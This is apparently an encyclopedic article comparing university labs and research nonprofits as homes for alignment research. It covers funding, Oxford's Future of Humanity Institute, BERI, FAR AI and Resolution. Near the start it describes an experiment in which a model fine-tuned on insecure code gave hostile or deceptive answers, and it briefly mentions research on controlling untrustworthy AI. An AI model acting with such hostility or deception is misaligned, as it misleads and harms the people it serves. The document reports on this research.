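# Research nonprofits and university departments as homes for alignment science

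## University labs, research nonprofits and alignment science

Alignment science is the experimental and theoretical study of whether AI systems pursue their intended aims, and why they sometimes do not. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most researchers outside these companies work in university labs or independent research nonprofits. A few government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute, also run research teams.

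An experiment that Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, ran with collaborators in 2025 gives a fair idea of the field. The researchers fine-tuned a finished language model, which means they trained it further on a small, chosen set of examples. The examples all concerned one narrow task, writing computer code with hidden security flaws. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code and scored the answers. They put the same questions to a second copy, fine-tuned on sound code, to check that any change came from the flaws and not from the extra training. The model trained on flawed code gave hostile or deceptive answers to some of the unrelated questions, though nobody had trained it to do so. Alignment scientists want to know why this happened and whether the ordinary training that companies use has similar side effects.

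Such work needs a model that researchers can alter. They can download an open model, or pay for a fine-tuning service from a company that doesn't release the model itself. The work also needs chips, though far fewer than building a model takes. Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* put the training of a leading model at more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine-tuning experiment on a mid-sized open model can run on one machine with a few graphics processors. Engineers who write and run the code matter as much as people with ideas. The group has to work quickly because companies replace their models within months, and a finding about last year's model may interest nobody. It is easy to read too much into a result as odd as the one above, so the group also needs critical readers who will try to refute it.

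### How a university lab runs

A university lab is a research group led by a faculty member and made up mainly of PhD students and postdocs. The university administers the lab's money. In the United States, the faculty member, called the "principal investigator" in grant language, first writes a proposal and a budget. The university's sponsored-projects office checks both against the funder's rules and submits them in the university's name. If the funder agrees, the university is the legal recipient of the award and is responsible for how the professor spends it. The office signs the agreement and opens an account, which the professor can then use for the purposes in the budget.

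The university then does the hiring and buying. Its personnel department sets salaries within the university's scales, and its purchasing office may ask for competing quotes before ordering an expensive machine. As it spends the grant, the university also charges overhead, a percentage that pays for buildings and administration. The grant typically covers a student's stipend and tuition, plus the professor's summer salary, since many US universities pay faculty for only nine months a year.

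Academic funding and hiring move slowly. The National Science Foundation, a main federal funder of computer science, tells applicants to expect an answer in about six months. Departments admit PhD students once a year, so a grant that arrives in May can pay for students already in the lab but will not bring in a new one until the autumn of the following year. The student then stays for five or six years, writes the papers that make up a dissertation, and leaves with a degree, so the lab by design loses its most experienced people at about the time they become most useful.

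### How a research nonprofit runs

A research nonprofit is an independent charity that employs its own researchers and gets most of its money from grants and donations. Its founders register a corporation under state law and appoint a board of directors, which approves the budget and can dismiss the chief executive. They then ask the Internal Revenue Service to recognise the corporation as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. That status exempts it from income tax and lets US donors deduct their gifts.

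Recognition as a charity usually takes months, and some groups never seek it. They instead use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives money and signs contracts for a project in return for a percentage. Ashgro Inc, for instance, hosts Orthogonal, a very small alignment group. In the fullest version, the sponsor legally employs the staff and owns the project's money, so the project's leader, much like a professor, relies on someone else to sign contracts.

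Once a nonprofit has its own charitable status, a donor can pay a grant directly into its account, and the director can offer someone a job or rent chips the same week, within the budget the board has approved. The researchers are ordinary employees who are not working toward a degree and have no set leaving date. But they lose their jobs when the nonprofit's grants stop. A university also has tuition fees and often an endowment, and a tenured professor keeps their post when a grant runs out.

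Research nonprofits often have one main donor. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. US tax law discourages such dependence. To count as a public charity, an organisation must normally get at least a third of its support over five years from the general public, government or other public charities. One private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. A charity that fails the test comes under the stricter rules for private foundations, though new charities have a few years' grace.

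A research nonprofit files a public tax return, Form 990, every year. It shows revenue, spending and the pay of the directors and best-paid staff, but the public copy leaves out the names of a public charity's donors. With extensions, it can appear almost a year after the period it covers. A university lab publishes no comparable return because its accounts are included in the university's, and the finances of a project under a fiscal sponsor are just as hard for outsiders to see.

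### What law and custom allow

Private US universities and research nonprofits are both 501(c)(3) charities, and neither may campaign for a candidate or pay insiders more than their work is worth. Both may apply for federal grants, although some programmes accept only universities, and Transformer describes federal agencies' interest in alignment research as limited. The biggest legal difference is that a research nonprofit cannot award PhDs unless a state authorises it to, so one that wants doctoral students has to share them with a university.

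Most US universities refuse contracts that give a sponsor a veto over publication, partly on principle and partly because export-control law exempts research that can be freely published. A nonprofit can sign a confidentiality agreement with an AI company, test a model before its release and keep some of the results private. A professor can often do the same as a private consultant, commonly for up to a day a week, but would find it hard to involve students. Universities also tend to send every study with human participants to an ethics board, whoever funds it, though federal rules require this mainly for federally funded work.

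Tenure protects professors who take up unfashionable subjects, as alignment was for many years. It does not protect their research groups. Oxford, for example, closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Nonprofit staff have no such protection, and the board or the main donor can end a line of research by declining to fund it.

### What a comparison can rest on

University labs and research nonprofits differ in pay, overhead, computing power, training and credibility, and these differences leave some trace in budgets, job adverts or publications. Transformer estimates that the average PhD stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Nonprofits compete for the same people and set their own salaries. Credibility is the hardest difference to measure because a professor's title, peer-reviewed papers and a record of being right all contribute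 to it.

No funder has randomly assigned researchers or grants to universities and nonprofits, so there is no controlled comparison of the two settings. The evidence consists of case histories, budgets and counts. Researchers also choose their setting. A team that wants to hire ten engineers and publish within weeks will tend to found a nonprofit, but it would probably have been fast anywhere. A researcher who likes teaching will tend to stay at a university. If nonprofits produce more papers per person, or better-known ones, the cause may be who went there and how much funding they received.

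### The size of the field

The newest field-wide count dates from September 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, a wider field that takes in misuse and policy as well as alignment. Roughly 600 of them did technical work, twice the author's figure for 2022. The post lists the technical groups one by one, with founding dates and staff numbers, but does not divide them by type of institution. Sorting the groups still active in 2025 by hand gives this split:

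| Type of institution | Groups | Staff (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | 136 |
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 32 | 274 |
| Companies | 15 | 163 |
| Government bodies | 2 | 51 |

On these figures the nonprofits employ twice as many people as the university groups, but the figures overstate the gap. The list counts Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, so the nonprofit total is at least ten too high. It also includes three organisations, with a combined 48 staff, that mainly train or house other people's researchers. Without these the nonprofits have about 216 staff, still well above the university total. The average group has about eight people in both categories.

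The count is a decent census of organisations devoted to AI safety, but it misses many academics who study the subject, and this is probably its larger error. The author found the groups through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites, which favours organisations that describe their work as "AI safety". An academic who works on technical safety objected in the comments that many university researchers do this work full-time without using the label, and suggested looking for more at Chinese institutes. The author accepted the first point. The list has one Chinese university group, at Peking University. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a tally by the consultancy Concordia AI of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 alone, and describes the country's research groups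 as concentrated at universities.

The only figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year, and at that pace the 620 people on the list would number nearly 800 by December 2026.

### Geoffrey Irving's new organisation

In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously a researcher at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, announced his departure in a blog post, *Reflections on AISI*. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research there. When he left DeepMind, he had believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside an AI company. He now thought this was true only of some work, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale, or research that needs complete access to the inner workings of the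 newest models. He wrote that company teams had settled on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent groups might find the strategies that work.

The organisation launched within weeks. Clark (2026) reported the launch in the 15 June newsletter *Import AI 461*, under the organisation's original name, Sequent. It is now called Resolution. It combined researchers from the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had earlier left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work there. In its launch post, Resolution said it planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which would make it larger than nearly every nonprofit in the 2025 count, and to use AI heavily to speed up its own research.

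The founders gave two reasons for staying out of the AI companies. They wanted to be free to speak out loudly if they found only obstacles to alignment, and they feared that urgent company work would pull them away from unusual ideas. Their case for one big nonprofit over several small ones was mostly practical. A large organisation can spread the cost of the security that companies may demand before sharing their strongest models, and it offers donors one place to give. A handful of research directors will choose their own topics and staff, much as professors do in a university department.

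According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new nonprofit's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Of the total, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, reported in 2025 that the grantmaker had put a little over $205 million into all its work on advanced AI, including at universities, since January 2024. Resolution has now been promised more than three-quarters of that sum. It pays "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but does not match the share packages of the AI companies.

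Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders acknowledge in the launch post that drawing experienced researchers away from other groups may leave beginners with fewer places to learn.

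## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that threatened them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project in the Faculty of Philosophy. It was one of the earliest university groups to employ people on AI safety, and for several years it took in beginners. It grew to about 40 staff, fell out with the faculty and closed on 16 April 2024.

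Most accounts of what went wrong come from people who worked at the institute. The longest is Anders Sandberg's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg, a researcher there from 2006 until it closed, calls the report a kind of oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed a wider group, including people who had criticised the institute's management, but the chair of the faculty declined to comment. Ough's magazine, *Asterisk*, receives money from Coefficient Giving, which was also the institute's largest funder, but Ough is more critical of the institute than Sandberg is.

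### From three researchers to forty

The first money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom, a junior member of the philosophy faculty at the time, heard that Martin wanted to fund research about the future and made his case to the university's development office. He got enough to employ a few people for three years.

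In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and Sandberg concedes that they took on some topics to pay the bills. A European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement occupied much of the first few years. Later the reinsurer Amlin paid for a study of whether many insurers could fail at once because they relied on the same few catastrophe models. Amlin's £0.9 million made up about a fifth of the institute's income up to 2016.

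AI became a main subject at the institute through a book Bostrom began in 2009 about existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its members also began publishing at AI conferences, partly to answer AI researchers who doubted there was any real science in AI safety.

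Up to 2016 the institute had received about £4.2 million from the Oxford Martin School (which Martin's gift had created), Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. With this money the institute opened a two-year programme for young researchers and began to fund doctoral students across the university. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors, and was running out of desk space.

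Only some of these people worked on alignment, but a few later shaped the field. Jan Leike spent time at the institute before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Owain Evans, who later founded Truthful AI, worked with two of the young researchers on a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. AI developers still use the test.

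### Grants, hiring and dismissal

Sandberg describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The best-known example concerns one small grant. The funder and the university had both approved it, but the money couldn't be spent until it reached an account within the Faculty of Philosophy, which took 308 emails, read and written. The staff jokingly adopted "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work, which is more than three working days at five minutes an email. This was presumably a bad case, since nobody counts the emails when a payment goes smoothly. But the delay arose in the last administrative step, after everyone with a say over the research had agreed.

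The £13.3 million grant ran into a similar shortage on a larger scale. Sandberg writes that a large part of it went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze hiring altogether. The grant came with few restrictions, so after 2018 the institute had enough money but lacked permission to appoint researchers.

The rules also limited whom it could appoint. The institute wanted biologists, computer scientists and others besides philosophers, but Sandberg found senior hires whose home discipline lay in another faculty "nearly impossible to arrange". The obstacle may have been a lack of partner departments more than the rules themselves. The Global Priorities Institute, a newer group in the same faculty that studied how to do the most good, did recruit senior economists. Its advertisement for a *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* offered a four-year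 post in partnership with the Department of Economics. That institute had one obvious second discipline and needed only one such arrangement, whereas FHI would have needed several.

According to Sandberg, the institute also could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoc at an elite university, which in practice blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to avoid such constraints. Pay also had to fit the university's scales. Bostrom recalled a Yale law graduate who began as an unpaid intern doing office chores and rose to a badly paid administrative job.

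Dismissing someone was, in Sandberg's words, "basically impossible", so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. This let it take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg thought the short contracts put off people who mainly wanted a career. But they were hard on the staff, and they made the institute vulnerable if it could not hire, because with everyone on such contracts, between a third and a half of the staff would reach the end of their terms each year. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the arrangement "really bit us once we could not hire".

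### The Governance of AI programme leaves

The institute's largest team left in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The political scientist Allan Dafoe had set up the team in 2017 to work on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. According to Sandberg, it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the faculty's administration had imposed.

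The team itself gave a more specific reason at the time, in GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, but the university told the team that he could not hold both posts if GovAI was to remain an Oxford centre. The team chose to become independent. It had already considered founding a nonprofit, partly because administrative overhead would be much lower, and most of its members worked at other institutions anyway.

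Both explanations can be true, since a ban on dual appointments is a bureaucratic restriction. But the team attributed the ban to the university, while Sandberg blames the faculty. Timing may also have influenced the two accounts. In 2021 the team had reason to be polite, because several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to work with the new organisation. Sandberg had much less reason to be polite when he wrote his account three years later, as the institute closed.

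Oxford may have had good reason to refuse. One commenter on the announcement saw a severe conflict of interest in letting an AI company's employee help lead a centre that studies the regulation of such companies. By the time GovAI relaunched, Dafoe had become its president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was acting director.

The move seems to have been easy. In its relaunch post, GovAI attributed its plans to expand its training and events to the "greater flexibility" of its new form, and thanked Oxford for being "an excellent initial home". It stayed in the same building as FHI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, was its interim fiscal sponsor. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. FHI still had Open Philanthropy money that it could not spend.

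### The freeze and the closure

Former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty had worsened from 2018, when a new chair took over. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a longer account, describes a shared document from 2019 in which members listed threats to the institute's survival. Many named some form of administrative trouble, and the list included a hiring freeze.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, so it isn't clear who made the decision. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed the measures were meant to throttle the institute. It could sometimes negotiate an exception, but its junior researchers left as their contracts ended, and by June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size. Tanya Singh,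 who had run much of its administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours.

Senior staff asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but they told Ough that this was badly received. They considered handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer to the physics faculty and suspected the philosophers of sabotaging it, though Ough reports no evidence of this. Leaving was the only option that did not need Oxford's goodwill, and GovAI had just shown that it could work, but the staff were reluctant because they valued the connection with Oxford. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

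In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email he had written in 1996, and he released it himself with an apology. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he went back to work. The affair damaged the institute's reputation and left it without its director for months, but it did not cause the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier.

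Late in 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who came to ask him to return his computer.

Oxford has said very little about its reasons. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. The only fuller explanation comes second-hand from Bostrom, who says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. This explanation fits the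 unspent grant and the 308 emails quite well, but it does not explain why the faculty could not use some of the institute's own money to hire more administrators.

### The institute's share of the blame

In a section of his report called "Where we failed", Sandberg writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with its faculty. He adds that it made serious missteps in messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them, and that it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew.

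Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute's administration in its middle years, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filing risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing a research institute, but a faculty office that had to deal with such problems from forty people would have had less patience when they needed an urgent favour.

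Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of the institute's standing in the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year. Carla Cremer, once a scholar in the same programme, told Ough that stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that had to survive politically. She also thought much of the research was weak.

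Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and it employed more non-philosophers than philosophers.

The faculty probably did not object to AI as a subject, and it could evidently accept donations and open new institutes when they fit its plans. In February 2021, a few months into the freeze, Oxford's Philosophy Faculty launched an Institute for Ethics in AI with a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Within four months of closing FHI, the university announced another AI group in the same faculty, the Human-Centered AI Lab.

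Ough and others have pointed to the Global Priorities Institute as proof that a more conventional group could work under the same administrators. It published steadily in peer-reviewed journals and did not face a comparable freeze. But it closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its farewell page. The closure weakens the idea that FHI would have survived by behaving more conventionally, though without a stated reason it is not conclusive evidence.

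### What Oxford had provided

The staff's reluctance to leave suggests that they got something in return for the paperwork, and part of it was Oxford's name. One tabloid headline inspired by the institute's work attributed a warning about AI to an "Oxford boffin". Members of the institute gave evidence to the British parliament, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations. In the years before *Superintelligence*, probably few of these invitations would have gone to the same people at an unknown charity, though it is impossible to say how many.

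The first money also came through Oxford. Martin was giving to the university, and Bostrom could ask for a share because he already worked there. In 2005 hardly any donors were interested in existential risk, so an independent charity with the same programme would have struggled to pay three salaries.

Being part of Oxford also gave the institute a pool of doctoral students to choose from, which a nonprofit does not have. The institute's scholarships, which began in 2018, went to students in nearly every division of the university, including law, engineering, computer science and zoology. Oxford's departments had already admitted these students and would award their degrees, so the institute only had to find those whose subjects overlapped with its own and pay them.

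Oxford was also a good place to pursue odd ideas unnoticed, Sandberg writes, because it was an old university with many half-independent parts. Many of the institute's topics had once drawn sneers. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he compares Oxford to a coral reef of calcified institutions, full of crannies where colourful fish can hide, and says that FHI "grew too big for its hole". On this view the university protected the institute only while it was small. A group of four with a modest grant needs little from a faculty office, while one of 40 with £13.3 million to spend needs the office's help every day.

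Most of the people Ough traced have since worked outside universities. By 2025 several of them, including the philosopher Toby Ord, were at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit unaffiliated with the university. Sandberg joined an academic research institute in Stockholm that is not part of a university, and wrote that he was no longer sure modern academia was the best place for the research he wanted to do.

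### Philosophy and computer science

Most alignment research at universities happens in computer science departments, which work differently from a philosophy faculty. Philosophers need little besides salaries and a library. Their faculty exists largely to teach, and Bostrom complained that its idea of hiring was to replace one teacher of ancient philosophy with another after forty years. Sandberg believes that the Amlin project was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. Large computer science departments regularly work with companies, have staff who administer multi-million grants, and can hire programmers without having to justify the posts as relevant to philosophy. The unspent grant, the 308 emails and the trouble over other disciplines all arose mainly inside the faculty, and a computer science department would probably have handled them better.

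Other obstacles, including Oxford's pay scales and the difficulty of dismissing staff, would have been much the same in any department. According to GovAI, Oxford would also have refused to let Dafoe work for DeepMind alongside his university job whatever his department, although other universities do allow professors to divide their time with a company.

FHI was also unusual in that its members worked mostly with whiteboards and documents, so little can be learned from its history about buying chips or running large experiments. It came closest to needing what an alignment lab needs early in the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit led a project there that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have warned of the second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered the money. Much of the grant would have paid for outside software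 engineers, and the university found it too complicated to accept on those terms, so the extension never happened. A computer science department might already have had suitable engineers on staff, but if it had needed new ones within weeks, it would still have had to follow the university's hiring procedures.

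## BERI and FAR AI: nonprofits set up to serve university labs

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, had concerns close to FHI's and could pass some of its administrative work to a charity outside the university. It opened in August 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, directs it, and its members look for ways to build AI systems that are provably safe and beneficial. CHAI is part of Berkeley's AI research lab, so it did not have to fit technical work into a philosophy faculty, but like any campus group it had to hire and buy through the university.

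Andrew Critch, who has a part-time research post at CHAI, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in February 2017. The charity began with a volunteer director and a few part-time staff and contractors.

### What BERI does for a campus group

BERI's first jobs for CHAI were small. It hired an event coordinator for the centre's first conference, because CHAI was organising it at short notice and needed help outside office hours, when university staff were unavailable. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer while the centre went through Berkeley's process for hiring a contractor to maintain its website, which a student had been looking after. The developer usually made changes the day they were requested.

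In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 to do more of this. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it is "often difficult for academic institutions to flexibly spend funds" on technical and administrative support services. A university writes its hiring and purchasing rules for thousands of employees, and following them can take almost as long for a two-week job as for a permanent post.

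BERI's procedure is much shorter. An academic or a research group applies, and BERI decides whether the work fits its mission of reducing risks to humanity's survival. Accepted groups can then request what a project needs, such as a machine, a software licence or a specialist for a few weeks. BERI orders the item or signs a contract with the specialist, who works alongside the university's researchers. The money goes from donors to BERI and stays in its accounts, so the campus offices have little or nothing to process. The researchers pay nothing. In its 2023 call for applicants, BERI also offered food and the use of an Uber account, which it said were hard or impossible to get through a university.

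BERI can also take more risks in hiring. In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI said it normally gave new contractors a trial of about two months before offering a longer job, and it budgeted for several trials in each role. FHI's nearest equivalent was a contract of two or three years.

Besides web pages and conferences, BERI's proposal included hiring a machine learning engineer for CHAI, who would release the centre's software to the public, reproduce other groups' results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. PhD students have little reason to do such work because it rarely leads to a paper of their own, but working software looks good on the CV of an engineer who wants a job in industry.

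CHAI got engineers this way. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $705,000 in November 2019, part of which paid machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll for a year. Ian Baker, whom CHAI's *Our People* lists as a research engineer, was one of two machine learning engineers among BERI's best-paid employees in 2023. Russell's assistant works at CHAI and is also a BERI employee.

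In January 2022, BERI tried to measure its usefulness with an anonymous survey of 58 people at its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. BERI reported that, by the respondents' account, 35% of the projects it had helped would not have happened otherwise, and another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their time. These figures are probably too high, because BERI mostly chose people it had helped recently, about half did not reply, and those who did were receiving a free service that they presumably wanted to keep. But the 54% figure is believable because saving time is a modest effect.

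In 2017 FHI's research director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, hoped that Oxford might benefit from BERI's help too, and FHI and BERI were planning a few small projects. A charity like BERI can buy a laptop or pay an engineer, but it cannot renew a university's employment contracts, which was what FHI later needed most.

### BERI's size

By early 2024 BERI worked with 37 university groups and had a full-time core staff of two, according to BERI. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a copy of BERI's tax return for 2023, reports 30 employees, most of whom must have worked for particular groups or programmes. The universities BERI served that year included Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Oxford and Cambridge.

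BERI spent $7.0 million in 2023, but much of this had little to do with university labs. Its largest programme, at $3.7 million, was MATS, an independent fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. All its other programmes, including the university collaborations, cost about $2.5 million in total. In 2024 its spending rose to $7.6 million while its income fell to $5.8 million, and it covered the difference from reserves. By then it had spent about $31 million since its founding.

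BERI says on its web page *Our featured collaborations* that it has supported more than 105 research groups and projects, including fellowship programmes and policy initiatives as well as university labs.

BERI has few donors. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. A campus group that relies on BERI for an engineer therefore relies indirectly on the same small circle of donors that supports the independent nonprofits.

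### A technical team as a service

In July 2022 four researchers announced the Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR AI, a charity that would go further and supply research staff. Ethan Perez had just finished a PhD at New York University. Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons at Berkeley and Claudia Shi at Columbia were still PhD students. Gleave was one of Russell's students at CHAI and had earlier worked at DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Adam Gleave*.

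FAR AI's founders had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no hiring pipeline and no institution to employ them. Capable engineers who wanted to work on AI safety had no obvious first job in the field. FAR AI would hire the engineers and lend them to the researchers.

The launch post describes BERI as offering "operations as a service", while FAR AI would offer "a technical team as a service". BERI mostly hired specific people at a partner's request. FAR AI would recruit, train and manage its own team, so a researcher who needed an engineer for four months would not have to find one or worry about what happened to them afterwards. The engineers would be hourly contractors on renewable terms of six to twelve months. The service was free at first, and FAR AI planned to charge heavy users at cost later.

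FAR AI would also be more selective than BERI. If researchers asked for more help than its team could give, its leaders would choose the projects they thought most promising. A professor who used BERI kept control of the project and of the person working on it, while one who used FAR AI would be borrowing from an organisation whose leaders had their own views on which research was worth doing.

### From service to research organisation

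According to its launch post, FAR AI was at first concentrating on its four founders' research plans and trying out a collaboration with two professors' labs, David Krueger's at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley. It became an independent charity in October 2022, after most of a year under a fiscal sponsor. Gleave finished his PhD in 2023 and stayed on as chief executive.

By then FAR AI described itself differently. Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, which draws on FAR AI's tax filings, gives its mission as incubating and accelerating research that is "too resource-intensive for academia" but that industry is not yet ready to commercialise. That is a research organisation's mission, and it mentions universities only as places where the work could not be done. In its 2024 tax return FAR AI still mentioned supporting outside researchers through collaborations, mentoring and operational help,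 but only in the last sentence about its research programme.

The launch post had already prepared the way for this by describing an organisation that would recruit and train its own engineers and rank projects by its own judgement. Such an organisation could work without clients once it had a few senior researchers, and FAR AI had four among its founders. Charging for the service would also have been difficult, since a professor would have needed a grant that could cover another charity's engineers.

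FAR AI continued to provide services, but to the field as a whole. It runs a shared office in Berkeley with 40 to 50 members from various organisations, holds workshops for researchers from companies, universities and governments, and passes on money as grants. From 2023 it was also the fiscal sponsor of the Safe AI Forum, which brings scientists from different countries together to discuss extreme risks from AI. The forum became independent in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). In July 2026 FAR AI held a workshop in Seoul for nearly 200 people, and later that month it announced its first office abroad, in Singapore (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026).

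### Money and staff

According to the copy of its 2024 tax return on Siviq, FAR AI had income of $24.3 million that year and spent $8.6 million, both about three times the 2023 figures. It had 22 employees.

| FAR AI's spending in 2024 | $ million (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Its own research | 2.96 |
| Events and workshops | 1.96 |
| Grants to other researchers | 1.46 |
| Shared office in Berkeley | 1.14 |
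| Administration | 1.09 |
| Total | 8.60 |

About a third of the money went to research, which produced 12 papers. Much of the rest paid for things that people at a university take for granted, such as seminars, conferences and a building where researchers meet. All the grants went to Europe.

US accounting rules explain the gap between income and spending. A nonprofit normally records a firm promise of several years' funding as income in the year of the promise. At the end of 2024 FAR AI had $22.5 million in net assets, of which donors had reserved $14.8 million for particular purposes or later years.

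In January 2026 it announced that it had secured more than $30 million in new commitments during 2025. The main funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), were:

- Coefficient Giving;
- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy whose grant pays for research on deception and disinformation by AI;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported BERI;
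- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University;
- the AI Safety Fund, which has the support of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies.

That is an unusually wide range of funders for an alignment nonprofit. Resolution's $160 million, for comparison, comes from Coefficient Giving alone. But FAR AI did not publish how much each funder gave, so one of them may still provide most of the money. Its earlier donors are also hard to identify. The largest sums that Kindora lists came from National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts from which private donors recommend grants, so the donors' names do not appear in the records.

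FAR AI planned to use the new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also planned a technical AI governance team and a fellowship programme for at least 20 people a year.

FAR AI earns a little of its income by testing models for AI companies. It limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*. It may sign confidentiality agreements and keep silent about unreleased models, but it refuses contracts that would stop it from commenting on publicly available ones.

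### Beating KataGo

Engineers contributed to one of FAR AI's first projects, which involved KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In the launch post, the founders named KataGo as a system that newly hired research engineers might test for weaknesses.

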